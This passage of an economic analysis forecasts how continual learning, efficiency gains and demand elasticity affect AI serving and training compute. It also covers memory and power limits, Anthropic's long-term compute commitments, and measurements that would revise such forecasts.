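But customers may also give AI more work because it has become better. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would need to give it only 20 per cent more work at the old price to cancel the saving in compute from learning, and about 70 per cent more to cancel the savings from both developments. Customers who trust an agent with larger projects could easily give it that much more work.

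If supply and demand started in balance, the supply of compute grew 2.6-fold again, and serving kept the same share of chips, supply would meet only 78 per cent of the extra-large demand at the end of the ordinary year. With learning and an elasticity of 0.5, it would meet 93 per cent. Learning would have saved a good deal of compute per task, but demand would still exceed supply, so every chip would still be in use.

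### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the 2.8-fold case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Growth in serving compute |
|---|---|---|
| Token growth without learning | 5 to 20 times | 1.4 to 5.6 times |
| Fall in compute per token, with token growth unchanged | 2 to 5 times | 4.2 to 1.7 times |
| Elasticity | 0 to 1.5 | 2.3 to 4.0 times |
| Tokens saved by learning | 10% to 50% | 3.2 to 2.4 times |
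| Share of tokens served from private full copies | None to 5% | 2.8 to 5.4 times |

Token growth affects the forecast most, partly because of the width of the ranges, but also because a forecaster who overestimates it by 10 per cent overestimates compute by 10 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a similar error in tokens per task changes compute by only about 5 per cent, because customers offset the rest by changing how many tasks they run.

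The last row assumes that private copies take 20 times as much chip time per token as a shared model, which is about right for a customer with 30 requests running at once on the rack described earlier. Moving one token in twenty to such copies would nearly double the compute used for serving. The way providers store what a model learns could therefore affect chip demand more than the number of tokens the learning saves. Most of this increase would disappear if adapters or notes worked well enough to replace private copies.

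The second row overstates the effect of efficiency, because people use more tokens when they are cheaper. If compute per token fell fivefold instead of threefold and the elasticity was 0.5, token use would grow 12.9-fold instead of tenfold. Serving compute would then rise 2.2-fold, not 1.7-fold. Forecasters who vary each input separately often miss this effect of efficiency on token use.

All these figures leave out research and training, which take most of the compute at some laboratories. Suppose a laboratory uses a quarter of its compute for serving and the rest for research, and its research compute triples. Its total compute then grows 2.8-fold if serving grows 2.3-fold, and 3.2-fold if serving grows 4.0-fold. The response of customers, which changed serving compute by 70 per cent, therefore changes the total by only about 15 per cent. The growth of research compute makes a much larger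 difference, since the total grows 2.2-fold if research compute doubles and 3.7-fold if it quadruples.

### Different resources and different horizons

An efficiency gain can reach users within weeks, while a new power line takes years to build. The same gain can therefore shorten queues this year, change chip orders next year and affect the need for power stations only near the end of the decade.

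| Resource | Within a year | One to three years | Beyond three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Laboratories fill spare time with other experiments | Depends on whether the largest training runs keep growing | Shared updates may replace some retraining, while better AI researchers may want more experiments |
| Serving chips | Shorter queues | Depends on how much more work customers give AI | Depends on whether learning needs private weights |
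| Memory | Smaller caches ease the shortage, long contexts worsen it | Supply stays tight, so savings are especially valuable | New factories ease the limit |
| Power | Little change while all chips are busy | Grid connections limit growth | Lasting savings can reduce the number of sites |

Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better training methods may not slow the construction of large sites, because laboratories can use those methods to train stronger models. Continual learning could change where training takes place, because a small update to a shared model may need only part of a large cluster, and thousands of customers' adapters can be trained on separate groups of chips in different places.

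Memory demand should be forecast separately from demand for arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. An agent that keeps months of work in its context adds to that shortage even if it does little arithmetic. Using a small trained cache instead would ease the shortage but require extra arithmetic, so the choice between the two methods could move memory demand and FLOP demand in opposite directions.

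### The risk in long commitments

Companies have to reserve chips and power years ahead, so they can't wait for good forecasts. In the filings for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, most of it for computing, and it raised the figure to $900.9 billion in an amendment on 10 November. Payments run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights, so Anthropic may not have to pay all of it.

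| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

The payments for the coming year look manageable if growth continues. If Anthropic's compute spending kept rising fourfold a year from its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would total about $100 billion over the next twelve months. The commitments equal only about 70 per cent of that amount.

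The following three years are riskier. If compute stayed at 58 per cent of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times its current pace, to pay $117 billion a year for compute. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

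Efficiency can make this mismatch worse. Suppose better software halves both the compute and the price per task, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5. Customers run 41 per cent more tasks, but revenue falls by 29 per cent and 29 per cent of the serving chips become idle. The bill for committed compute stays the same, so it rises from 58 to 82 per cent of revenue. At an elasticity of 1.5, revenue and the number of serving chips the company needs would both rise by 41 per cent.

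Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Because the minimum is set in dollars, it protects revenue even if tokens get much cheaper. It also weakens the link between efficiency and price that the elasticity rule assumes.

Buying too little computing power is also risky. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a shortage could send customers to competitors, while too much capacity could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. Demand has since grown quickly, and the commentator taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic will suffer for having underestimated it.

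A standard rule for ordering stock before demand is known gives the best percentile to plan for:

percentile = cost of one unit too few / (cost of one unit too few + cost of one unit too many).

If unused capacity is worthless, the company loses a dollar for every dollar it spends on capacity it doesn't use. If it can rent missing capacity later at a 30 per cent premium, each dollar of shortfall costs an extra 30 cents, and the company should plan for the 23rd percentile of forecast demand. If the premium is only 11 per cent, it should plan for the 10th. If no capacity is available to rent and each dollar of compute would have earned $1.72, the average in the third quarter, each dollar of shortfall loses the company 72 cents, and the best choice is the 42nd percentile. Amodei's choice therefore looks cautious on these figures, but the rule doesn't account for the risk of bankruptcy, which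 is a good reason for a company with such large commitments to be cautious.

Compute use could stay high even if there were a surplus of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner spreads the building cost over five years, running costs make up only about a tenth of the total. Rents could therefore fall by almost 90 per cent before the owner would save money by switching the chips off. Low rents would also attract research and low-value work, so the chips could stay in use while their owners lost a lot of money.

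Lenders and cloud companies share the risk. In June, Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The IEA says data-centre investment has grown too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. A year of disappointing revenue could therefore reduce chip orders even if token use kept rising.

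### Measurements that would change a forecast

The most useful measurements separate a fall in compute per task from a change in the number and size of tasks.

| Measurement | Would raise a forecast | Would lower a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents and usage quotas | Rents rise although capacity is growing | Rents fall faster than better chips can explain, and quotas disappear |
| Compute per completed task, including the cost of learning | Training and note-keeping use up the savings | Total compute falls for the same work |
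| Size of tasks as agents gain experience | Customers hand over much longer projects | Customers give agents the same work as before |
| Customers' total use, across all providers, after a price cut | Use grows by a larger factor than the price falls | Most of the increase comes from switching |
| How providers store learning | More customers need private full models | Notes and shared models are good enough |
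| Research compute after a better training method | Laboratories run more or larger experiments | Laboratories leave chips idle or reduce orders |
| Use of committed capacity | Companies fill it early and buy more | Companies resell it or use their termination rights |

Chip rents are public and change quickly, so they are a good early warning of changes in demand, but they can't show why demand has changed. An AI provider could find out more by giving a random half of its new business customers an agent that learns and the other half one that doesn't, at the same price per token. After six months it could compare the compute per completed task and the total compute per customer. If the learning agents used 30 per cent less compute per task but their customers used 20 per cent more compute overall, a forecaster should raise the estimate of serving demand. Repeating the trial at different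 prices would show how much of the extra use came from lower costs and how much from better work.
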